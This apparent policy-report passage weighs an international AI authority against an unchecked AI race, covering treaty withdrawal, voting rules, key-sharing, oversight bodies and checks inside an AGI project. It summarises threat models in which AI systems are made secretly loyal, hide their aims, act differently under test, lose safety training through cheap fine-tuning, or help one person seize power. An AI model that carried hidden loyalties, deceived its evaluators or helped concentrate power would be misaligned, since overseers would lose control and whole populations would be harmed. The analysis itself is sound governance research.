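Supporters of a halt have the opposite worry, that an authority governments can dissolve whenever they like may not hold back a dangerous technology for long enough. Scher and colleagues think the halt they propose could last for decades, and it would need both the US and China to take part throughout.

Suppose each of the two countries had a 3 per cent chance every year of getting a government that wanted to leave. The chance that both would stay for 30 years would be 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16 per cent. If the yearly chance were 0.5 per cent, it would be about 74 per cent. A long halt therefore needs members that are very unlikely to want to leave in any given year.

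States sometimes leave a treaty or international body just when its restrictions matter most to them. Japan and Germany gave notice to the League of Nations in 1933, and Italy followed in 1937, so the League lost three of the countries it most needed to restrain. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia. A government that feared a rival's secret AI project might leave an AI authority for the same reason.

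A treaty can last even when its members can easily leave. A country can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, yet only North Korea has announced its withdrawal since the treaty took effect in 1970. The treaty initially had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Most of them stayed because they still preferred a world with fewer nuclear powers. Withdrawal and expiry clauses can therefore let members leave or end a treaty without making its collapse likely, as long as members still see the danger it addresses.

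How much risk of a permanent authority is worth accepting depends on the likelihood of the danger it is meant to prevent. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Bostrom says the strength of his case for global governance is "roughly proportional" to the probability that a technology will exist with which a few people could devastate civilisation. Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without decisive action. He doubts this is often true, because many problems once called intolerable turned out to be less bad than the attempted cures.

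Enforcing a ban on dangerous training does not require an authority that can never be removed. The ban has to survive changes of government for as long as the danger lasts, but the agency that enforces it does not need to own superior AI or an army. If nearly all its members turned against such an agency, they could still shut it down. An authority that owned superintelligence could enforce the ban even after every member had changed its mind, so no member could be sure of ever being able to end the authority.

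## Which checks could prevent abuse?

The founders of an authority would have the most control over it when they signed its treaty, so they would need to build in any checks then. Proposals include legal limits, voting rules, separate bodies for separate tasks, physical control of the machines, and openness to outsiders. International organisations have long experience with the legal and political checks, but almost none with the checks designed for AI.

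### Limits written into the treaty

A treaty could give the authority a closed list of powers, such as counting chips and reviewing large training runs, and forbid everything else. Such a list can fail if it is interpreted loosely, as happened at the IMF. A court can help by ruling on what the list covers. In 1993 the World Health Organization asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would break international law. In July 1996 the Court declined to answer, by 11 votes to 3, because the legality of weapons lay outside the organisation's work on health. But the Court could rule on the limits of that work only because the organisation had asked it a question. Only states can sue or be sued there, so a company harmed by an AI authority could not bring a case.

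With an expiry date, an authority's supporters must win a vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win one to end it. Suppose a permanent authority has ten members and a two-thirds rule. Seven members must then agree to dissolve it. If it instead closes after five years unless seven vote to renew it, any four can end it by withholding their votes. Renewal can become routine, though, as it has for the Security Council's committee on weapons smuggling. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would also dislike a rule that let four governments end it.

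The right to withdraw protects a government only if leaving would harm it less than staying. Under the MIRI draft, a country without chip factories might tolerate a good deal of abuse to keep its supply of chips. The right also does not protect people whose government wants to stay.

### Yassin Kadi and the terrorist list

The Security Council's list of suspected terrorists is a good test of what an outside court can achieve. In 1999 the Council ordered all states to freeze the Taliban's money, and soon extended the order to people it linked to al-Qaeda. A committee of the Council's fifteen members adds names by consensus. In the early years, people on the list had no hearing and could not appeal to anyone independent.

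The committee added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to the UN's list in October 2001. He denied supporting terrorism. The EU copied the list into a regulation, which froze his money in Europe, and he challenged that regulation in the European courts. In September 2005 a lower court ruled against him because it held that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out the Security Council's orders.

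On 3 September 2008 Kadi won his appeal. The European Court of Justice's *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008) explains that the judges could test the EU regulation against fundamental rights, although they could not review the UN resolution behind it. The EU had never told Kadi the evidence against him, so he could not defend himself. The judges accepted that a freeze has to come without warning, so that a suspect cannot move the money first, but said the EU then had to give its reasons as quickly as possible. They left the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

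The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the UN committee's reasons and put him back on the EU's list on 28 November 2008. A court annulled that decision too, in September 2010. The Commission, the EU's Council of ministers and Britain appealed. The European Court of Justice dismissed their appeals in its second judgment, on 18 July 2013, because nobody had produced evidence to support the allegations against him (European Court of Justice, 2013).

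Kadi waited almost seven years for his first favorable judgment and nearly twelve for his last. Both applied only in the EU, and the UN committee was not a party to either case. The judgments still put pressure on the UN Security Council, because European governments could not obey both their own court and the committee. In December 2009 the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. Kadi applied, and the committee removed his name in October 2012, before the European case had ended.

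### What the Ombudsperson can and cannot do

People on the list can write to the Ombudsperson directly. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *For Future Petitioners* states that they do not need a lawyer. The Ombudsperson questions governments, usually interviews the applicant, and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee votes to keep it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. Before that, a single committee member could keep a name on the list.

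*Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) reports that by September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process and granted 71 of the requests, about 70 per cent. This rate doesn't show how many names on the list were mistakes, because people with a good case are more likely to apply, and because the Ombudsperson asks whether a name belongs on the list now, which may be many years after the committee added it. The process is faster than Kadi's lawsuits but still slow. The committee granted one request 14 months after receiving it in June 2023.

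Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who then held the post, reported that his office still lacked full autonomy from the UN Secretariat. He had no deputy, and the UN's cash shortage was making it hard to arrange interviews abroad. Seven governments had not answered his questions in the two cases completed during the previous six months. The post had been vacant for almost a year in 2017 and 2018.

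The Ombudsperson's current mandate also ends in June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, while the sanctions have no expiry date. The committee added another name in March 2026 (UN Security Council, *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry*, 2026). The founders of an AI authority would do better to set an expiry date for its powers and make the office that reviews them permanent.

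The Ombudsperson covers only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list. People on the UN's other sanctions lists, such as those for Libya and North Korea, apply to a weaker office, the Focal Point for De-listing, which cannot get a name taken off a list by recommending removal.

An AI company would need a stronger court than Kadi had. Suppose an authority wrongly ordered its members to stop selling chips to a company in Kenya. A European court might annul the EU's ban, but most AI chips come from American designers and Taiwanese factories, so the company would still have trouble buying any. Even a 14-month delay could ruin it. The treaty would have to create a tribunal that could overrule the authority, decide cases within weeks, and see secret evidence. The Ombudsperson needed 22 standing agreements or arrangements with governments to see classified information, so an AI tribunal would have to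 negotiate its access before the first dispute.

### The arithmetic of voting rules

A voting rule that makes abuse harder also makes emergencies harder to handle. The table compares three rules for an authority with ten members of equal weight. Its last two columns assume, for illustration, that each member independently has a one-in-five chance of supporting a particular abuse and a one-in-five chance of wrongly opposing a particular emergency measure.

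| Rule | Members who must collude to abuse a power | Members who can block an emergency act | Chance that the abuse passes | Chance that the emergency act fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 6 | 5 | 0.6% | 3% |
| Two thirds | 7 | 4 | 0.09% | 12% |
| Unanimity | 10 | 1 | 0.00001% | 89% |

The second and third columns always add up to eleven, so each additional vote needed for an abuse reduces the number needed to block a rescue by one. Requiring unanimity would almost rule out abuse but make the authority useless in most emergencies.

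Real members would not decide independently. If one strong state controlled its own vote and three others, it would need only two more for a simple majority. Under the two-thirds rule it would need three more, but its four votes would already be enough to block any action against itself.

A double majority rule requires decisions to pass two separate counts. Most EU laws need the support of 55 per cent of member countries, together containing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so neither the large countries nor the small ones can impose a law on the others. Forethought's proposed joint AI project would similarly count both founders and voting shares. Counting members protects less if the strongest member can buy the support of small countries cheaply.

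Rotating seats stop a fixed group from running the authority for decades, but newcomers may know less than those who stay. Malanjum notes that the permanent members of the sanctions committee have access to his office's old reports, while the other members may not. Temporary members also attract offers of money, as the studies of aid to Security Council members found.

Founders could ease the conflict by matching each voting rule to the harm that a mistake would do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests simple majorities for decisions that a board can reverse and supermajorities for those it may be unable to reverse. In an authority with ten members, three votes might be enough to halt a training run for three days, and seven might be needed to extend the halt. Three hostile members could then halt a rival's work repeatedly, so the treaty would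 have to require new evidence for each halt.

What happens when a vote fails also matters. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the existing limits stay in force if the Executive Council cannot reach consensus on changing the rules. In the project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, developers must stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before training a model or using it internally, and can continue only if a supermajority of the board agrees. A minority could therefore halt a dangerous run, but it could also halt a safe one for political reasons.

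### Separate bodies for separate tasks

A treaty could let one body write the rules, a second inspect, a third judge disputes and a fourth impose penalties. Someone who wanted to punish an innocent laboratory would then have to corrupt several of them. The MIRI draft does little to separate these roles, since the council that runs its agency also hears disputes. The US and China could still check each other's evidence, but a company in Brazil would have no independent judge.

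Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who estimate an AI project's risks from those who manage them, since managers have a reason to call a risk acceptable. She draws on a 1983 US National Research Council report about hazardous chemicals, which recommended a clear distinction between the two tasks but not separate staff, because they might stop talking to each other. She thinks the stakes justify separate teams for AGI, with frequent meetings to share information. She would also keep the officials who track rival countries apart from the developers, because exaggerating a rival's progress could justify moving faster.

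Dividing an authority's powers among separate bodies fails as a check if one government has heavy influence over all of them. The US, for example, could supply the authority's best engineers, a quarter of its budget and the intelligence its judges rely on. The treaty might limit how many senior posts citizens of one country could hold, much as American law lets a single party hold at most three of the five seats on the board that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons sites. Limiting a country's share of the world's expertise would be harder.

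### Chips, keys and switches

Encrypting a model stops anyone without the keys from using it, even if they are willing to break the law, whereas a treaty works only if people obey it. Under Forethought's plan, data centres would be spread across the founding countries, and six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt a stored model. As with votes, requiring more keys makes abuse harder but also makes it easier for a minority to block legitimate use. If opening a model takes seven keys out of ten, any four holders can prevent it, and losing four keys would make the model permanently unusable.

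Founders would need to decide separately who could shut down a data centre. If any member could do it alone, a captured authority would be easier to stop, but one angry government could switch off a computer that another country's hospitals were using. Requiring three members to agree would reduce that danger but give anyone plotting to misuse the authority more time.

Isolating data centres from outside networks, the usual protection against theft, makes remote kill switches hard to provide. Forethought's plan relies on kill switches for every founder. However, Hastings-Woodhouse, who discusses a project run by the US alone, would isolate its training data centres, which rules out shutting them down remotely. Even the US president would have to send the order through a designated person inside the project. If a joint project adopted both ideas, each founder would need its own people at every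 site, and the host country's soldiers could remove them.

The simplest physical limit is to bar the authority from owning powerful AI. Its inspectors could test a model at the developer's site and leave without a copy. This limit would not work for a joint project, whose purpose is to build such a system. It also leaves the most capable AI with companies and national governments.

### Who inspects the inspectors?

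An authority could publish its decisions and the reasons for them, so that outsiders could notice if it treated one country's companies more harshly than another's. But it would often leave things out for security reasons, or use security as an excuse. People applying to be removed from the UN Security Council's terrorist list used to receive only a summary of the Ombudsperson's report. In June 2024, the Council adopted a compromise and decided that they should receive the full report, except for passages that raise security concerns.

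The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (2026) audits UN spending, evaluates programmes and investigates misconduct. It describes itself as operationally independent, but it also assists the Secretary-General, who runs the organisation. In 2005 an inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, found that the office had too few auditors to examine the UN's oil-for-food programme in Iraq properly, and that its funding depended on the managers it was auditing. An AI authority's auditors would need a budget that its director could not cut, and they should report directly to its members.

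Whistleblowers can reveal what auditors miss, but they need protection from the organisation they expose. In 2014 Anders Kompass, a senior UN human rights official, gave French authorities a confidential report that French soldiers had sexually abused children in the Central African Republic. The UN suspended him in April 2015 and did not clear him until January 2016.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel modelled on one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three reviews an employee's technical objection, ideally with members from outside the employee's chain of command. In her version, a representative could speak for the employee, who would remain anonymous and could appeal. The channel would have to resolve the dispute, whereas some existing channels only make sure that managers hear about it. In a small laboratory, colleagues might still guess who had complained.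 An international authority would also need every member state to promise not to prosecute its citizens for revealing abuse.

### Checks inside an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse based her design on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Its seven features are rules for reporting dangers, procedures for pausing, a board with binding powers, audits and risk estimates, planning for international crises, research on verification, and limits on automated research. She takes no position on whether the US should centralise AGI development.

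Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line:

1. The employee asks a designated colleague to carry out the halt. This colleague does not interact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. The employee explains the halt to the audit and risk teams, perhaps within an hour.
3. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.
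4. The board decides whether to resume training or extend the halt, and the developers must show that resuming would be safe enough.

This procedure could also stop managers who were secretly training a model to obey them, if an employee noticed. But Hastings-Woodhouse wrote it mainly to prevent accidents, and her paper doesn't cover the wider danger of concentrated power. She mentions an "internal coup" only as one of five crises to plan for, and suggests emergency shutdowns or military intervention in response. Military intervention might stop a group of engineers, but it would be a poor safeguard against a president, who commands the military.

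Oversight would also become harder as AI took over more of the research. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if AI made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it. She therefore wants a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the work. A project that feared a rival would be tempted to raise that limit, and its board would find it hard to judge what the project would give up by doing so.

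*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and auditing them for hidden loyalties. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks them to. If such training worked, it would partly replace the check that soldiers and officials have sometimes provided by refusing a dictator's orders.

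Whoever controls a model may be able to remove its refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, undid much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models may resist this better, but an owner with the full model and thousands of chips could try much harder. A joint project could require several founders to use their keys to approve any retraining, but the refusals would then be only as secure as those keys.

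A plotter could also divide a coup into harmless-looking tasks and give each to a different copy of the model. In an international authority, even an honest model might fail to identify whose orders were legitimate. If the director ordered a halt to all American training runs, the model would have to distinguish a lawful emergency measure from the start of a takeover, and refusing a lawful order could also be disastrous.

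Nobody has tested such refusals in a real attempt to seize power. Laboratory tests provide limited evidence because models can sometimes tell they are being tested and behave differently. No government has tried Hastings-Woodhouse's full set of features in an AGI project, either. Her precedents for individual features, such as the Toyota rule, come from workplaces where staff mostly agree on what counts as an accident.

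### Checks that could fail together

Combining several checks is safer than relying on one, but perhaps by less than it seems, because the checks could fail together. An authority strong enough to frighten its members could defeat many checks at once, because governments might vote as they were told, hand over their keys and ignore the court. Six checks that each had a one-in-ten chance of failing would all fail only once in a million cases if their failures were independent, but a shared cause such as fear would make joint failure more likely.

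The table compares the checks against the four fears. "Coercion" here means harsh enforcement that the founders intended. The last column shows which checks depend on members the authority could one day coerce.

| Check | Capture | Mandate expansion | Coercion | Lock-in | Depends on members it could coerce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list of powers, with a court | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, to carry out the court's rulings |
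| Expiry date | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, to refuse renewal |
| Right to withdraw | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, to leave despite threats |
| Supermajority or double majority | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, and it can make dissolution harder | Yes, to vote freely |
| Rotating seats | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes, to give up and take over seats |
| Separate bodies for separate tasks | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, to fund and defend each body |
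| Chips and keys in many countries | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes, to keep hold of them |
| No powerful AI of its own | Partly | No | No | Yes | Less than the others, while it lasts |
| Audits, publication and whistleblowers | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, to act on what they learn |
| AI that refuses to help seize power | Untested | No | No | Untested | Partly, if members must approve retraining |

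## Would a race without an authority concentrate power more?

Even an authority with all these checks might abuse its power. Its defenders reply that states would also risk a dangerous concentration of power without one. Companies and governments are racing to build more capable AI, and the race could end with one company, state or person far ahead of everyone else. Nobody would have agreed to that outcome, and no treaty would limit what the winner did with its power.

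### How the first developer could end up governing the world

William MacAskill sets out the argument in the Forethought essay *AGI and World Government*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A company or government builds AGI and has to decide whose instructions the system will follow. By default its own board has the last word, so the board also controls the later systems that the AGI helps to build.
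2. AGI takes over AI research, and progress becomes so fast that superintelligence soon follows.
3. Competitors that were only months behind are now far behind in what their systems can do.
4. Unless somebody stops the leader quickly, it can dominate everyone else. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other states without bloodshed and prevent them from developing superintelligence.
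5. The leader then decides what happens next. It has become a world government in practice, and it will share its power only if it wants to.

MacAskill calls this speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long the burst of progress lasts, and whether the leader can manage without outside suppliers. He also takes seriously the possibility that bottlenecks slow everything down and competitors soon catch up.

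He considers a private company the least likely kind of developer to become a world government, because its home state has an army and could seize the company once it looked dangerous. He would still prefer governments to lead the first project, because a company's AGI would probably obey the company's chief executive or largest shareholders, and a state that took over in a crisis would act hastily and leave other countries out. But *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026), a forum version of the essay, concedes that governments face fewer checks than companies, so a state project might concentrate power more.

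Other countries could restrain a single leading state by threatening war or withholding parts for chip factories until it gave them a copy of its AI. MacAskill admits that this would be harder against a coalition, which would have more military power, might contain the whole chip supply chain, and would face fewer potential opponents. The joint project he favours would therefore weaken some checks that a race leaves in place.

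He relies instead on the members to check one another, since several democratic leaders are less likely than one to want an autocracy. A shared crisis could weaken this protection by pushing them all in the same direction.

### How one person could take over

Even if no country dominated the others, a race could put one person in charge of the country that was ahead. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

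The most overt way to concentrate power is to replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, with AI that obeys one leader. If an army hurriedly buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority, the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

A chief executive might also tell the AI systems that do his company's research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually some of those would control weapons. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 the deception was still basic and easy to detect. It would be harder to detect if the company had much better AI than its auditors.

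The third danger is exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest AI company could have 10²³ FLOP per second of computing power by 2030. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an expert-level AI at once. A few executives who kept these copies to themselves would have more help with hacking, weapons design and political strategy than any government has today.

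If a company's AI did a growing share of a country's work, the company could legally buy most of the country's resources and might not need a coup to take power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) examines an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

Whoever seized power in the leading AI country might then dominate other countries, so that country's domestic politics matter to people everywhere. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post announcing the research, suggests that similar methods could allow someone to take over the world.

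These arguments show that a race is dangerous, but a single international project might not be safer, because its director could use the same three methods. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they must do so to reduce other risks.

### Washington restricts two models

In June 2026 the US government showed how much control a state can already exercise over AI without a treaty. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, according to *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an AP story in Broadband Breakfast. The company offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a much smaller group.

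On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. The order applied inside and outside the US and included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling the models for all its customers. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, as The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes.

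Anthropic said the letter gave no specific security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it had seen the method used only to find minor software flaws. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that the government feared military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models.

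Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed more than 100 "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026) described them in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* as American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Other firms stayed cut off. On 30 June, after a review, the department lifted the restrictions on both models, Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

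Defenders of an authority can point out that one government decided within a day who around the world could use a leading model. A company in Kenya had no vote on the order and no tribunal to hear its objection. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Critics can reply that the restrictions lasted only 18 days and that Anthropic's older models stayed available. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in making the order look unnecessary, and finding minor flaws is a narrow test of a model's abilities. Still, a customer who lost Fable could turn to a competitor, which would be impossible if an international project had a monopoly.

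The order also supports MacAskill's view that a company is unlikely to overpower its own government, at least with today's AI, since Anthropic obeyed despite disagreeing. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist, according to CNA. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) reports that a US judge threw out the Pentagon's directive. So a private company and a court had together placed some limits on the state, and doing so would be harder if the government owned the only frontier developer.

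### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading competitors in the race, addressed the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI named two ways AI could go very badly, loss of human control and concentrated power. He said no person, company or country should use the most powerful models to "impose their worldview on everyone else", according to The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”*. He warned that a company or country that trusted only itself with AI could use that belief to justify almost anything.

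Altman also wanted accountable governments to shape the most important decisions, instead of leaving them to "labs in San Francisco alone" (The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). His rule about countries would also apply to the US government, although Trump had promised the day before to keep the US in the lead.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that "no company and no nation can manage this alone", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). His claim is about managing AI's risks and is weaker than Altman's claim about dominance. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* lists his proposals: a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, ways for states to verify each other's commitments, common safety tests, and warnings about incidents. An inspectorate or standard-setter could handle all of these, but none would stop a developer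 from gaining a commanding lead.

Both executives have mixed motives. They invited limits on their own companies, but common rules could give those companies an advantage if smaller competitors found them harder to meet. The executives' warnings are evidence that people inside the race see a danger of dominance, but weaker evidence that an authority would prevent it.

The defenders' argument also assumes that the race will continue unless an authority stops it. Altman told the Council that companies could slow down, had done so on their own before, and would again. Yoshua Bengio called the race "the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. If they are right, companies or national governments could slow AI development without creating a world body. But a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that doesn't,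 and Bengio concluded that governments should agree on binding international rules.

### Rivals, short leads and open models

Critics of an authority argue that competition already limits any developer's power. Leads have usually been short. OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. R1 was an open model, so anyone could download its weights and run it.

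Estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones vary with the method. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, it put the average lag at about three months, using a broader index. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the cost of developing the leading models grows about 2.5-fold each year, but that poorer developers can often match a given model a year or two later, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling.

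Many developers come close to the frontier, but few lead. According to data cited by Davidson and colleagues, only four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have since. Yet by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. In September 2026, The Korea Times still called the US and China the two dominant players in AI.

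The number of effective rivals also depends on whom they are supposed to restrain. Three American companies can restrain an ambitious chief executive because they can expose and outbid one another. They would be much less effective against an American president who could order all three to obey. Only developers abroad, or people who already had a strong open model, would be beyond the president's direct reach.

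Open models are hard to take away, because no government can recall every copy. They can also help people defend themselves. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents, because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools (Mint). He concluded that the world needed open-source AI more than ever. But a downloaded model does not improve by itself, so it protects people less if the leading developer's systems keep getting better.

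A joint AI project would remove many of these checks on purpose. Its members would ban rival frontier models and perhaps restrict open ones, and would have to rely on their own votes and keys instead. One reader who replied to MacAskill and Hadshar instead wanted institutions that have no single point of failure and could survive several failures at once. Another pointed out that nobody has tested democratic government when its leaders could seize so much power so quickly.

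The objection is weaker against an agency that limits everyone's training and owns no AI. Under the MIRI draft, companies would keep the models they already have, so nobody would gain a new monopoly. But the draft would also stop those who are behind from training the larger models they need to catch up. Bostrom's open global investment proposal, by contrast, would spread ownership without necessarily banning competitors.

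### How fast a lead grows

The two sides disagree most about how much of an advantage a developer would get from a lead of a few months. If AI did the research and progress became nine times as fast, a three-month lead would equal 27 months of progress at today's speed.

Davidson and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They cite a forecast that gives a 40 per cent chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, a competitor four months behind would face a gap like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three years apart. The forecast is one researcher's estimate, and nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research.

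Even then, the follower would need only four months to reach the leader's present level if nobody interfered. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use that time to buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their training runs. Hacking might take days, but a robot army would need factories, which take much longer to build. A government that noticed could also cut off the leader's electricity or chips.

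| Condition | When it favours an authority | When it favours rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | AI automates it, and a few months' lead becomes years of progress | Shortages of chips, electricity or time for experiments slow it down |
| Access to the best models | The leader keeps them for itself | Customers and competitors get them soon |
| Dependence on others | The leader can act without outside suppliers or human staff | Suppliers and staff can refuse to help |
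| Location of rivals | One government controls all the leading developers | Several independent states have comparable AI |
| Design of the authority | It owns no AI and limits every developer | It has a monopoly and its members cannot restrain it |

The first condition matters most because it changes the effect of the others. Several independent rivals can restrain a leader that is slightly ahead, but they may not be able to restrain one that is years ahead.

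### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple calculation can show how the speed of a lead affects the choice. For each path, the chance of a permanent concentration of power is the chance that somebody ends up with power that nobody can check, multiplied by the chance that, if that happens, nobody can later undo it. All the percentages in the table are invented for illustration.

| Path | Does a lead grow fast? | Chance of unchecked power | Chance that nobody can undo it | Chance of both |
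|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Joint project with a monopoly | No | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Race | Yes | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Joint project with a monopoly | Yes | 15% | 80% | 12% |

If leads grow slowly, the race is safer in this example because competitors can catch up with anyone who abuses a lead, whereas the joint project has banned competitors. If leads grow fast, competitors offer little protection, and the project's advantage is that several governments would have to collude or fail before one person took control.

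Nobody knows in advance which case will apply. With a 10 per cent chance that leads grow fast, the overall risk is 3.3 per cent for the race (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 24) and 5.7 per cent for the joint project. With a 40 per cent chance, it is 10.2 per cent for the race and 7.8 per cent for the project. The race is riskier only if the chance is above 25 per cent, the point at which both risks are 6.75 per cent.

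The race could again be safer if the members' votes and keys checked the project less well than the table assumes. With the chance of fast growth still at 40 per cent, this would happen if the project's chance of unchecked power in the fast case were above 22.5 per cent instead of 15. Someone who expects rapid progress can therefore still reject a joint project if they think one member would control it.

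The calculation is different for an agency that forbids large training runs and owns no AI. Suppose it has a 4 per cent chance of gaining unchecked power and, if it does, a 10 per cent chance of keeping it for good. The chance of both is 0.4 per cent. The larger danger is that somebody breaks the ban in secret while all competitors obey it. If leads grow fast, suppose the secret developer has a 60 per cent chance of gaining unchecked power and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance of keeping it for good. The chance of both is then 48 per cent.

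If there is a one-in-five chance that the ban fails in this way, the total risk is about 10 per cent (0.4 + 0.2 × 48), well below the 24 per cent risk from a race. If the ban fails more than about 49 per cent of the time, the agency is worse than a race, because it holds back everyone except the cheater. The agency's advantage over a race would therefore depend more on whether its inspectors could find a hidden data centre in time than on its voting rules.
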